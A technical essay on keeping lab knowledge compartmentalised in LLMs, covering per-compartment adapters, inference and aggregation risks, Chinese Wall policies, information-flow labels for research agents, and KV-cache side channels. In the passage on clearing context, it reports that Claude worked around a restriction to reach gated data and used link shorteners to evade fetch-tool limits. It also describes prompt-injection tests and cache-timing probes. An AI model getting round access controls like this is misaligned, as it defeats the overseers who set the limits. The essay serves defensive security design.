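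Grimes, Kuo and colleagues divide knowledge much more finely in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (ICML 2026). Their method confines what the model learns from each training sequence to a small set of weights. The operator can then switch off any combination of documents, even for a single query in a batch, without affecting the other queries. This could allow a lab to set separate permissions for each memo without retraining. The team reports strong results on TOFU, a test of whether a model can forget selected invented authors. A lab would also need to know how well the model combines the remaining documents, especially when a question draws on several of them.

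### Two models for everyone

*DOMBA* uses two models, however many combinations of clearances there are. It divides the access levels between them, because a separate model for each level would be trained on only a small part of the organisation's text. It then combines the two models' predictions with an average that stays low if either prediction is low.

The harmonic mean is one such average. For probabilities p and q, it is 2pq/(p + q). If both models give a word a high probability, such as 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.55. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.01, the result is about 0.02, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.46. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller probability, so a secret that only one model was trained on is unlikely to appear in the answer. The system then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

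The paper reports that this protects restricted information while keeping the model about as useful as one without protection. However, the averaging has the same effect whoever is asking. If one model were trained on Data and Training and the other on Architecture and Serving, the combined model would suppress the Data secrets even for the researcher, who is allowed to see them. It would retain what the two halves share, such as the lab's vocabulary and the usual form of its reports. The researcher would still need a Data adapter to get the secrets.

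DOMBA also gives weaker protection than isolation, because every answer still depends on restricted files to some extent. Its protection depends on how the files are divided. If a Serving memo quotes a fact from the Data files, both models may learn it, and the average will not suppress it.

### Serving the adapters

A server needs only one copy of the base model to run many union adapters. It can group requests from several users and calculate W0x for all of them together, then add each user's correction, B(Ax).

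The memory required is modest for the sets that people hold. A rank-8 adapter with 21 million weights takes up about 42 megabytes at two bytes per weight. If a union adapter's rank grows in proportion to its number of compartments, the 37 adapters in the example take up about 4.7 gigabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter base model. Adapters for all 1,023 sets would need about 215 gigabytes, so the server would probably keep most of them on disk and load them when needed. Storing a separate copy of the base model with each correction added would take about 590 gigabytes for just the 37 sets.

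Adapters can also use much less memory than long prompts, and they can be faster. When Charakorn and colleagues asked a model to find a number in a 128,000-token document, reading the document took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while using a generated adapter took less than 50 megabytes. Liu and colleagues' model took 11.0 seconds to answer a set of questions with a generated adapter and 14.2 seconds with the passage in its prompt. Some of the memory saving disappears when many clearance sets are in use, because the server has to keep a separate cache of the lab's standard instructions for each adapter.

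### Testing and withdrawing combinations

Researchers have found that adapters can be safe on their own but unsafe together, so the number of combinations to test also grows. The lab in the example would have to test all 37 clearance sets before using them, whether it serves them with union adapters or combines single adapters. It would also have to retest about 11 of the sets after each change to a compartment.

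The lab could keep this manageable by collecting routine corrections and retraining once a month. But if someone finds an Architecture secret misfiled in a Training memo, the lab has to immediately withdraw every adapter trained on that memo. Until replacements are ready, the researcher would have only the Data adapter.

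## Clearances that may be held separately but not used together

Before the lab trains a union adapter on Data and Training, it has to decide whether anyone should have the two together. Every method of combining adapters takes the answer for granted:

1. The user may see everything in compartment X.
2. The user may see everything in compartment Y.
3. Anyone who may see both may also see whatever follows from the two together.
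4. Therefore, the server may give the user any answer computed from X and Y.

The third premise can be false. Suppose the Data files record that a model trained on 12 trillion tokens, and the Training files record that the run took 7.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate the operations in a training run, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

C ≈ 6ND

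Solving for N gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 12 × 10¹²), or about 100 billion parameters. Using only the Data and Training clearances, the researcher has worked out the model's size, which the lab keeps in Architecture. Isolation hasn't failed, since the answer would be the same if the lab deleted every Architecture file.

### When the whole is more sensitive than its parts

Database researchers call this the inference problem. For example, if a payroll system hides individual salaries but shows totals for any group, anyone can work out an employee's salary by subtracting the total without that employee from the total with them.

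In the related aggregation problem, combining items reveals no single restricted fact, but the collection needs more protection than any item in it. For example, the Data files list what a model is trained on, and the Training files describe how it is trained. A rival with only one of these would need many expensive training runs to work out the other, but a rival with both would know how to make the model. The lab might reasonably show a contractor either compartment but not both.

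The White House order of 2009 allows American officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), a NASA rule that applies the order, requires the compilation to reveal an "additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists reported that an earlier order had the same test and that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

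*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, grants that it may seem obvious that unclassified items should stay unclassified when combined, and stresses that classification is costly. The lab could restrict a single item instead of the combination, since one could argue that if the items add up to a secret, at least one of them wasn't harmless. This works for the model's size, because the lab can move the total number of operations from Training to Architecture, but it works badly for the recipe. No single item completes the recipe, so the lab would have to close most of one compartment to people who need it.

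### The Chinese Wall model

Financial firms have long had a rule that an analyst who knows one company's secrets must not advise its competitor, because the two companies' information is safe only when kept apart. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) puts this rule into mathematical form. Its model sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict classes, such as banks or oil companies. Each analyst may read the files of at most one company in each class. A new analyst may start with any company. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open Bank A's but may never open Oil Company B's.

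The lab could put Data and Training in one conflict class for contractors. Each contractor could then work on either compartment, but choosing one would bar them from the other. Brewer and Nash prove that a conflict class needs at least as many people as it has compartments, so the lab would need at least two contractors. If both contractors chose Data, neither could work on Training.

A fixed list of clearances can't fully express this policy. With three classes of three companies, there are 27 ways to pick one company from each class, and an administrator could assign each analyst one of these in advance. But the analysts would lose their free choice, and the list would be little help when someone fell ill, because whether a colleague can take over depends on what that colleague has already read. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula, the standard military model, could represent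 either the free choice or the prohibition, but not both. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, nevertheless enforced the policy with a lattice, an ordering of security labels.

The lab also has to consider past clearances. A contractor who finished a Data project last year may still remember the data mix, so withdrawing their Data clearance doesn't make it safe to grant them Training.

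Information can also leak through a third compartment. Suppose one contractor holds Data and Serving, and another Training and Serving. If the first quotes the data mix in a Serving memo, the Serving adapter learns it, and the second contractor has both halves of the recipe. Brewer and Nash prevent this by strictly barring anyone who can read one company's files from writing to another's, unless the information is disguised. Training a union adapter would break this rule, since it writes the contents of two compartments into one file. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) relaxes the rule and updates the list of conflicts after each write. In the lab, Serving would conflict with Training once the memo was filed in Serving.

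Brewer and Nash let everyone read disguised information and assume that the disguise works, but it may not work completely. For example, if the Training files gave the number of operations only to the nearest power of ten, 10²⁵, a contractor who knew the number of tokens could still work out that the model had between about 44 and 440 billion parameters.

Conflict classes are also a poor fit for the lab's compartments. If Data conflicts with Training, and Training with Architecture, a single class for all three would also separate Data from Architecture, even if that pair were harmless. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* treats conflict as a relation between two sets of files, but some conflicts involve more than two compartments. Suppose the lab kept the length of a run in one compartment, the number of processors in a second and the number of tokens in a third. Someone with all three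 could work out the model's size, which any two would leave uncertain. The lab should therefore be able to forbid combinations of any number of compartments. Forbidding a combination also forbids every larger one that contains it, so the lab doesn't have to list the larger ones.

### Conclusions that no document contains

A union adapter can supply a conclusion that nobody has written down. During training, the same weights have to predict thousands of documents, and one unstated fact may improve the predictions for many of them. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls it "out-of-context reasoning" when a model reaches a conclusion without the reasoning appearing in its prompt or its answer.

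The best-known demonstration is in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). The study gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their approximate distances and directions from other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each training document gave only one measurement, and none named the hidden cities. When asked directly, without writing out any reasoning, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

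GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt, though they made no special effort to help it succeed. So a lab can't assume a conclusion is out of reach just because a model misses it when given a few retrieved documents.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on single coin flips. A model needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time. Of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, 22 gave probabilities for each bias that were enough to identify the coin, as did all eight versions of GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

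These were favourable conditions, with thousands of similar documents about one hidden fact. The models did much worse on more complicated patterns, and the team thought it unlikely that models of that time would draw dangerous conclusions this way. A compartment's files are far more varied, although a long series of training logs might resemble the experiment's documents.

The researcher's calculation of the model's size is a different kind of inference because it combines a few specific facts. Models as small as 8 billion parameters can often do this if they are allowed to write out what they remember. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles, then asked it questions that each required information from several articles. The model had to write out the relevant articles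 from memory before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two collections.

| Training sequences | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| One article each | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| Two related articles each | 72.3 | 77.8 |

Llama may have known some of these facts already, which would inflate all four scores, so the gain from pairing articles is more informative than the scores themselves. If the lab packs Data and Training files into the same sequences, the union adapter should get better at joint questions, including those the lab doesn't want it to be able to answer. Judging by the first row, keeping the files in separate sequences would be a weak safeguard.

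Rewriting the files before training may help even more. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 609 articles in seven ways, including as case studies and as lists of direct and indirect consequences. On questions that span several articles, training on the rewrites raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 73.2 to 88.4 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 60.9 to 86.6. The high scores before training suggest that many answers were easy to guess or already learned. If a lab gave its rewriting model Data and Training files together, some consequences of combining them might appear in the new text. Reviewers could at least find those by reading it, which they can't do with a conclusion that exists only in the weights.

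A model seldom combines facts from separately trained adapters unless it writes out the steps, so merging adapters carries less risk of an unplanned conclusion than pooling the files. For facts learned in pretraining, newer models need to write out the steps less often. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions without written steps, far fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports another large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The ability is still fragile in small models, where Allen-Zhu found that 500 tokens of background text mostly removed the advantage 8-billion-parameter models had over guessing.

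### Whether the model adds anything to the clearance

A union adapter reveals nothing new to a careful researcher who is cleared for both compartments and has plenty of time, because they could read the files and draw the same conclusions unaided. If a conclusion would do serious harm if even one such researcher reached it, withholding the adapter isn't enough, and the lab has to withdraw one of the clearances.

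Most secrets of this kind stay secret because few people put the pieces together. Suppose 30 people hold both clearances, and each has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular conclusion in a year. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, so the objection has some force. But the expected number who notice is 0.6, whereas all 30 could get the conclusion by asking one question of a union adapter that has learned it.

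The adapter is faster mainly because it has already trained on all the files, whereas a person has to find and read them. Its reasoning can be quick too. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, without writing out its reasoning, correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, that time has roughly doubled every year since 2019.

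A model may also disclose a conclusion that the user wasn't looking for. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, gave six models 1,000 harmless tasks that required records from two to five sources. In one example, an assistant prepares an employee's expense report from a restaurant bill, a calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete clauses. The report, which goes to the employee's manager, mentions that the employee may be looking for a new job. On average, the models disclosed such a sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent of cases, although no single source supported it and the task didn't need it.

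The team built every case so that the necessary records also contained the clues, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but it shows that models rarely hold back when they have the clues. Instructions to be careful helped little, raising the average combined score for finishing the task and keeping the secret by about 3.4 points, from 20.4 out of 100.

The reply therefore outweighs the objection wherever the lab has been relying on the effort of combining the information to deter people from doing it. A union adapter removes most of that effort for everyone who holds that set of clearances, so the lab should approve the combination before training an adapter on it.

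### What the permission table has to record

So far, users could load any adapter trained only on compartments they were cleared for. Now they also need permission for the combination itself. The table shows three possible entries.

| Group | Combination | May one person hold both? | May the server combine them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researchers | Data and Training | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors | Data and Serving | Yes | No, one adapter per session |
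| Contractors | Data and Training | No, the first choice bars the other | No |

The second entry gives only limited protection, because a contractor can copy an answer from one session into the next. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes how a reviewer can find every step in such a chain acceptable and miss the harm the whole chain does. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested defences for agents that each hold part of the information. When each agent reasoned about what the questioner was trying to learn, leaks fell, but so did the quality of harmless answers. Letting the agents consult one another before answering balanced the two better. One adapter per session is reasonable if the lab mainly wants to stop the model from stating connections unprompted. If the lab doesn't trust the contractor with the conclusion, it needs the third entry.

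The server should refuse any combination that the table doesn't list. The lab would then only need to review the sets that people hold, such as the 37 in the earlier example, instead of all 1,023. Approving a set for combined use also approves every smaller set within it, which shortens the list further. A ban on combining two compartments has to cover merged adapters, summed outputs and prompts that contain answers from both, since each combines the same information.

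For each approved combination, the table should also state how to protect the combined files. A union adapter, like an American compilation, may need a higher classification than either of its compartments. The server also has to record contractors' past access, including which adapters they have queried, and check that record before granting them a new clearance.

Qiao and colleagues' definition of a leak suggests a way to review a combination. The lab lists conclusions it wants to protect, such as the model's size, then tests the Data adapter, the Training adapter and a trial union adapter on each one, letting them write out intermediate steps. If only the union adapter gets a conclusion right, the harm comes from the combination. If the Training adapter gets it right alone, the lab has filed something in the wrong compartment. The test only covers conclusions that someone thought to list,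 and the lab has to repeat it as the files change, because a single new log entry can supply a number needed to reach one of them.

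## Research agents that work in several compartments

The permission table controls which adapters a server may load for each user. This control is nearly enough when a person asks a question and reads the answer, but an AI research agent may work on one task for hours. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) models an agent as a language model that has tools and a memory and can exchange messages with other agents. Information the agent got from the Data adapter can stay in its memory, files and messages after the server unloads the adapter.

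A person who remembers a secret can decide to leave it out of a file, but anything in an agent's context can affect every word it writes.

### A session in two compartments

Suppose the researcher cleared for Data and Training asks an agent to add a check to the Training code that warns of sudden jumps in error, like the one last spring.

1. The server loads the Data adapter. The agent asks what changed in the training text last spring, and learns that a new rule removed near-duplicate pages from batch 412 onwards.
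2. The agent saves this in a notes file. It also starts a sub-agent, a second copy of the model with a smaller task, to list the other batches that the rule affected. The sub-agent's instructions include the rule.
3. The server unloads the Data adapter and loads the Training adapter. B_D A_D no longer enters any calculation, but the conversation, the notes and the sub-agent's instructions still contain the rule.
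4. Using the Training adapter, the agent finds that the error jumped at batch 412. It writes a check that raises a warning whenever near-duplicates disappear from the text, and gives batch 412 as an example in a comment.
5. The agent files the new code with the rest of the Training code.

The colleague cleared for Training and Serving can now read a Data secret in the Training code, even though the server never loaded a forbidden adapter for anyone. The Training adapter will also learn the secret the next time the lab retrains it. Deleting the comment wouldn't fully solve this, because a check for disappearing near-duplicates suggests that the lab has been removing them.

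### The high-water mark

The same problem arose on shared computers in the 1960s. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), described a system for classified government and military work. A user's job could open files from several compartments and then create a new file, and the system had to decide who could read it. ADEPT-50 kept a running history of the compartments that each job had touched:

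H₀ = ∅, Hₑ = Hₑ₋₁ ∪ Cₑ

Here Cₑ is the set of compartments attached to the file the job opens at step e. A new file takes the history as its label, and the system updates the label when the job closes the file. Weissman called the history the "high-water mark", after the bathtub ring that shows the highest level the water reached.

The history could never exceed the job's clearance, which was the set of compartments that both the user and the terminal were cleared for. A lab could apply the same rule with the task in place of the terminal. If the researcher is cleared for {Data, Training} and the lab has approved the task for {Training, Serving}, the agent gets only {Training}.

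When an agent loads an adapter, that should count as opening every file in the adapter's compartment, since nobody can tell which files shaped a particular answer. The session above has the label {Data} after the first step and {Data, Training} from the third step on. The new code is labeled {Data, Training}, so the colleague can't open it. This stops the leak, but it also prevents most of the people the check was meant for from using it.

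Because the mark never falls during a session, it tends to approach the agent's full clearance in long sessions. Suppose the agent also has clearance for Serving, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of needing a Serving file. After 50 steps, the chance that it has opened at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Everything it writes after opening one requires Serving clearance to read, even if the file turned out to be irrelevant. Weissman reported that the rule rarely classified a file too low, but tended to classify files too high if a job created them late, which is when agents usually write their results. The labels also spread between sessions, since an agent that reads an old {Data, Training} note takes on both compartments.

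The more compartments an agent's work draws on, the fewer people may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each item with the people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one item and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both. In a lab of 200 people where each compartment is open to 30 per cent of the staff, 60 people could read work that draws on one compartment. If clearances were independent, about 18 could read work that draws on two, and about 5 could read work that draws on three. Real clearances tend to cluster, so the numbers would probably fall less steeply.

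The agent could first write a general check with only the Training adapter loaded, leave the warning conditions to a settings file, and file the code under {Training}. It could then load the Data adapter and write the settings, so that only the settings would need both clearances. Someone would have to plan this split before the agent opens anything from Data.

Another way to widen the audience is to work out which inputs affected each output. *Sightline* (2026) uses "label creep" for labels from inputs that had no effect. Its method removed half of the label creep on an agent built on Qwen3-8B, with an episode miss rate of 3.9 per cent. That miss rate may be acceptable for catching malicious instructions, but under need-to-know a wrongly dropped label is a leak. The method also can't remove a loaded adapter's label, because the adapter affects every word the model writes.

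### Three ways to arrange the work

The lab can give the agent one combined adapter, have it switch adapters and clear its context each time, or use a separate agent for each compartment.

| Arrangement | Quality | Isolation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a combined adapter | Can use both bodies of knowledge at once, but merging loses facts that a union adapter keeps | Everything it writes requires both clearances | One context, and an adapter for each clearance set |
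| One agent that switches and clears | Each adapter works at full accuracy, but findings don't carry over | Each phase's output requires one clearance, if the clearing is complete | Rebuilding the context after each switch |
| One agent per compartment with a checked channel | Each adapter works at full accuracy, but joint work depends on what the channel lets through | Each agent's output requires one clearance, apart from what the channel releases | A context for each agent, and the checking |

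A combined adapter puts the session at {Data, Training} from the start, whereas a switching agent reaches that level only if it needs both compartments. This has no downside if everyone who will use the work holds both clearances, and a union adapter is then the simplest choice. It had the best quality in the tests by Jayaraman and colleagues. But those tests used single questions, so they don't show how well an agent with a union adapter would manage a long task.

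When an agent switches compartments, the server has to delete the conversation and stored calculations, stop the sub-agents and put the notes out of reach. ADEPT-50 had a similar problem with "classified residue". It filled main memory with zeros before giving it to another program, but its disks were too large for that, so it left the old data there and prevented programs from reading any part of a new file they hadn't yet written. A lab could likewise keep the agent's Data notes on disk, as long as the next phase can't open them. Telling the agent to ignore the notes would be much weaker protection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around a restriction to reach gated data and used link shorteners to evade limits in its fetch tool, so a restriction should depend on what the server has loaded and not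 on instructions.

Clearing the context suits an agent that does a Data job on Monday and an unrelated Training job on Tuesday, but not the agent in the example, whose Training work depends on the Data finding. The published tests of compartment adapters by Fleshman and colleagues and by Jayaraman and colleagues used separate documents and questions, so they don't measure how much clearing the context halfway through a task hurts an agent's work.

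### A checked channel between agents

With one agent per compartment, the Data agent and the Training agent keep separate contexts, notes and adapters, and communicate only through a channel that the server controls. Combining their answers as text avoids interference between the adapters, but it moves information across a compartment boundary.

*AgentSafe* (2025) assigns security levels to the information in each agent's memory and uses them to control what agents send one another. Its levels are ranked from low to high, so a lab with compartments would have to compare sets instead. A message labelled L may go to an agent with clearance set C only if C contains every compartment in L, so nothing labelled {Data} can reach an agent cleared only for {Training}. A channel from Data to Training is therefore useful only if someone has the authority to release particular facts from Data.

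Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that makes such releases easier to control. When a tool returns something that would raise the label of the agent's context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable on without reading its contents. In the lab, a coordinating agent could put the Data agent's answer into a report for the researcher while its own label stayed low.

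If the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask an isolated model that has no tools. The software restricts the form of the answer, for example to yes or no, and the label records this form. A policy can then release yes-or-no answers but not free text. The Training agent might ask whether the duplicate rule changed just before batch 412. A "yes" would be enough to finish the check, and the answer reveals at most one bit of Data information.

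But with 20 yes-or-no answers, an agent can find one value among 1,048,576 by repeatedly halving the range, which is enough to recover most filter settings exactly. The lab should limit the total number of answers about each secret across all sessions, because a per-session limit would reset whenever an agent started a new session.

The closest test of this approach is on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in which some of the data contains malicious instructions. With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped all the attacks. It completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, hiding information reduced the number of tasks completed by 6.3 per cent, so hiding seems to have only a small effect on office tasks. Research tasks may need more of the hidden text,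 and the tests did not involve compartments or adapters.

Information can also leak through what an agent does. If the coordinator contacts the Training agent only when the Data agent finds a problem, the contact reveals that there is a problem. Costa and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such leaks, because blocking them all would stop an agent from taking almost any visible action after reading a secret. *SPA: Securing Persistent LLM Agents Across Queries* (2026) (unrelated to the rewriting method called SPA) is stricter, and adds to each step's label the label of the context that led to the step. A simpler precaution for the lab would be to have the coordinator contact the Training agent on a fixed schedule, whether or not the Data agent has found a problem.

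### Sharing a cache between agents

Extra agents need extra memory, mainly for the keys and values in the KV cache, which are lists of numbers stored for earlier word fragments. To process a new fragment, each layer compares another list, the fragment's query, with the stored keys, then averages the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the key-value cache uses about 131 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so a session of 66,400 tokens needs about 8.7 gigabytes. Three agents with separate caches of the same session need about 26 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes that the model's weights take up.

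Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026), in *LRAgent*, reduced this for three agents that planned, used tools and checked the results, each with its own rank-8 adapter. The adapters changed the queries and values but not the keys. An agent's value for an input x is

W0x + B(Ax)

The server stores one copy of W0x for all the agents and only the eight numbers in Ax for each agent. In a second version, all the adapters have the same A, so the agents also share Ax and don't have to reprocess text that another agent has already read. The table shows accuracy on two question collections with Llama-3.1-8B, and speed on sessions of about 33,700 fragments.

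| What the agents share | HotpotQA (per cent) | ScienceQA (per cent) | Fragments per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.9 | 69.3 | 683 |
| The whole cache | 36.4 | 65.2 | 1,698 |
| Keys and W0x | 38.6 | 69.2 | 970 |
| Keys, W0x and Ax | 37.9 | 69.1 | 1,678 |

The last version is about two and a half times as fast as separate caches and loses at most one percentage point, which makes it well worth using when all the roles may see the same material.

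But it would break isolation between compartments. W0 contains no secrets, but above the first layer x does, because the first agent's adapter has changed the output of the layers below. If the Data agent reads a passage first, the Training agent reuses values that the Data adapter has influenced, even if the passage contains nothing secret. *ForkKV* (2026), which uses a similar split, acknowledges that sharing beyond the first layer is inexact for this reason. Jeon and colleagues found that the W0x parts of different agents' caches had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 on Llama. This similarity explains the good accuracy, but isolation requires that the Data adapter have no influence at all.

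Other designs make the shared numbers exact. *Activated LoRA* (2025) trains adapters that leave the base model's keys and values unchanged for text that comes before the adapter switches on, so several adapters can reuse the base model's cache. If 10,000 fragments are in the cache and 100 are new, the paper's formulas for computation give about 1 million operations per adapter for the first new fragment, compared with about 102 million for ordinary LoRA. Once the Data adapter begins to write, though, the keys and values for its words depend on that adapter. The server must not pass these to the Training agent, and should have the base model recompute them from any text the channel releases.

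*LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of replacing an adapter with a newer version while agents are using it. It freezes everything below the model's last block, along with the A matrices for keys and values, so the server can rebuild the cache for the new version without reprocessing the session. With 32 sessions of 8,000 fragments each on a 3-billion-parameter model, this was about 69 times as fast as reprocessing. The same method might allow exact switching between compartments if the fixed matrices came from public data, but an adapter confined to one block would probably hold far fewer facts.

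Even an exact cache is as sensitive as its text. *KVShareArena* (2026) warns that a cache may reveal its text to anyone who can read or probe it. Probing needs no special access. *CachePrune* (2026) describes an attacker who sends a guess at someone else's prompt and measures the response time. A fast response suggests that the text was already in the cache. The researcher could test guesses about an Architecture memo this way. A cache entry should therefore be available only to sessions cleared for both its text and every adapter that helped compute it.

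Keeping a separate cache for each user is safer but loses some reuse. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured reuse rates of 7.1 per cent within users and 25.5 per cent between users on one collection of conversations. On another, the rates were 31.5 per cent within users and 9.5 per cent between them. An agent that keeps adding to one long session should be closer to the second case and lose less reuse. The lab also has to clear cache copies outside the main server. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that production systems almost always store caches and send them between machines unencrypted.

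### Granting only what a task needs

All these problems are smaller if the agent starts with less access. Under the security principle of least privilege, each request gets only the access it needs. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies this principle to the inside of a language model. It defines privilege as the calculations a model can carry out while answering a request.

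Their method rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of up to r rank-one pieces and uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + ... + b_g a_g

Lowering g reduces the set of calculations the model can perform, and raising it again restores them. Each training step updates the model at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, so that it still works when the server lowers g. A monitor collects signals about each request, an allocator uses them to choose g, and an enforcer applies it.

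When a 1-billion-parameter model had to judge whether brackets were balanced, reducing g lowered accuracy most on the hardest problems. Starting with a low g and raising it only when the model was uncertain met the accuracy targets with a lower average rank, but needed extra passes through the model. Rauba and colleagues also reduced the rank of selected blocks in a half-billion-parameter model. This suppressed the model's knowledge of chemistry, or of chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects.

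A single setting g puts access levels in a fixed order, which doesn't fit compartments. The model can do everything at a higher setting that it can do at a lower one, so g can't give one agent Data without Training and another Training without Data. Choosing ranks separately for each block is more flexible, but the suppressed knowledge remains in the stored weights. The team warns that adaptive prompts or further training may recover it, and that the method doesn't guarantee safety by itself. The method might be useful for suppressing general abilities in the base model that an agent doesn't need, but for compartments it is safer to leave the adapter unloaded.

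Starting low also suits agents. An agent could begin with the base model alone and have the server load an adapter only when the task requires it, which would keep the high-water mark down. The agent shouldn't control which adapters are loaded, since a stuck agent will have a reason to ask for all of them. The researcher can set a limit at the start, such as {Training} for a job that only tidies log files, and the agent would have to ask the researcher before exceeding it.
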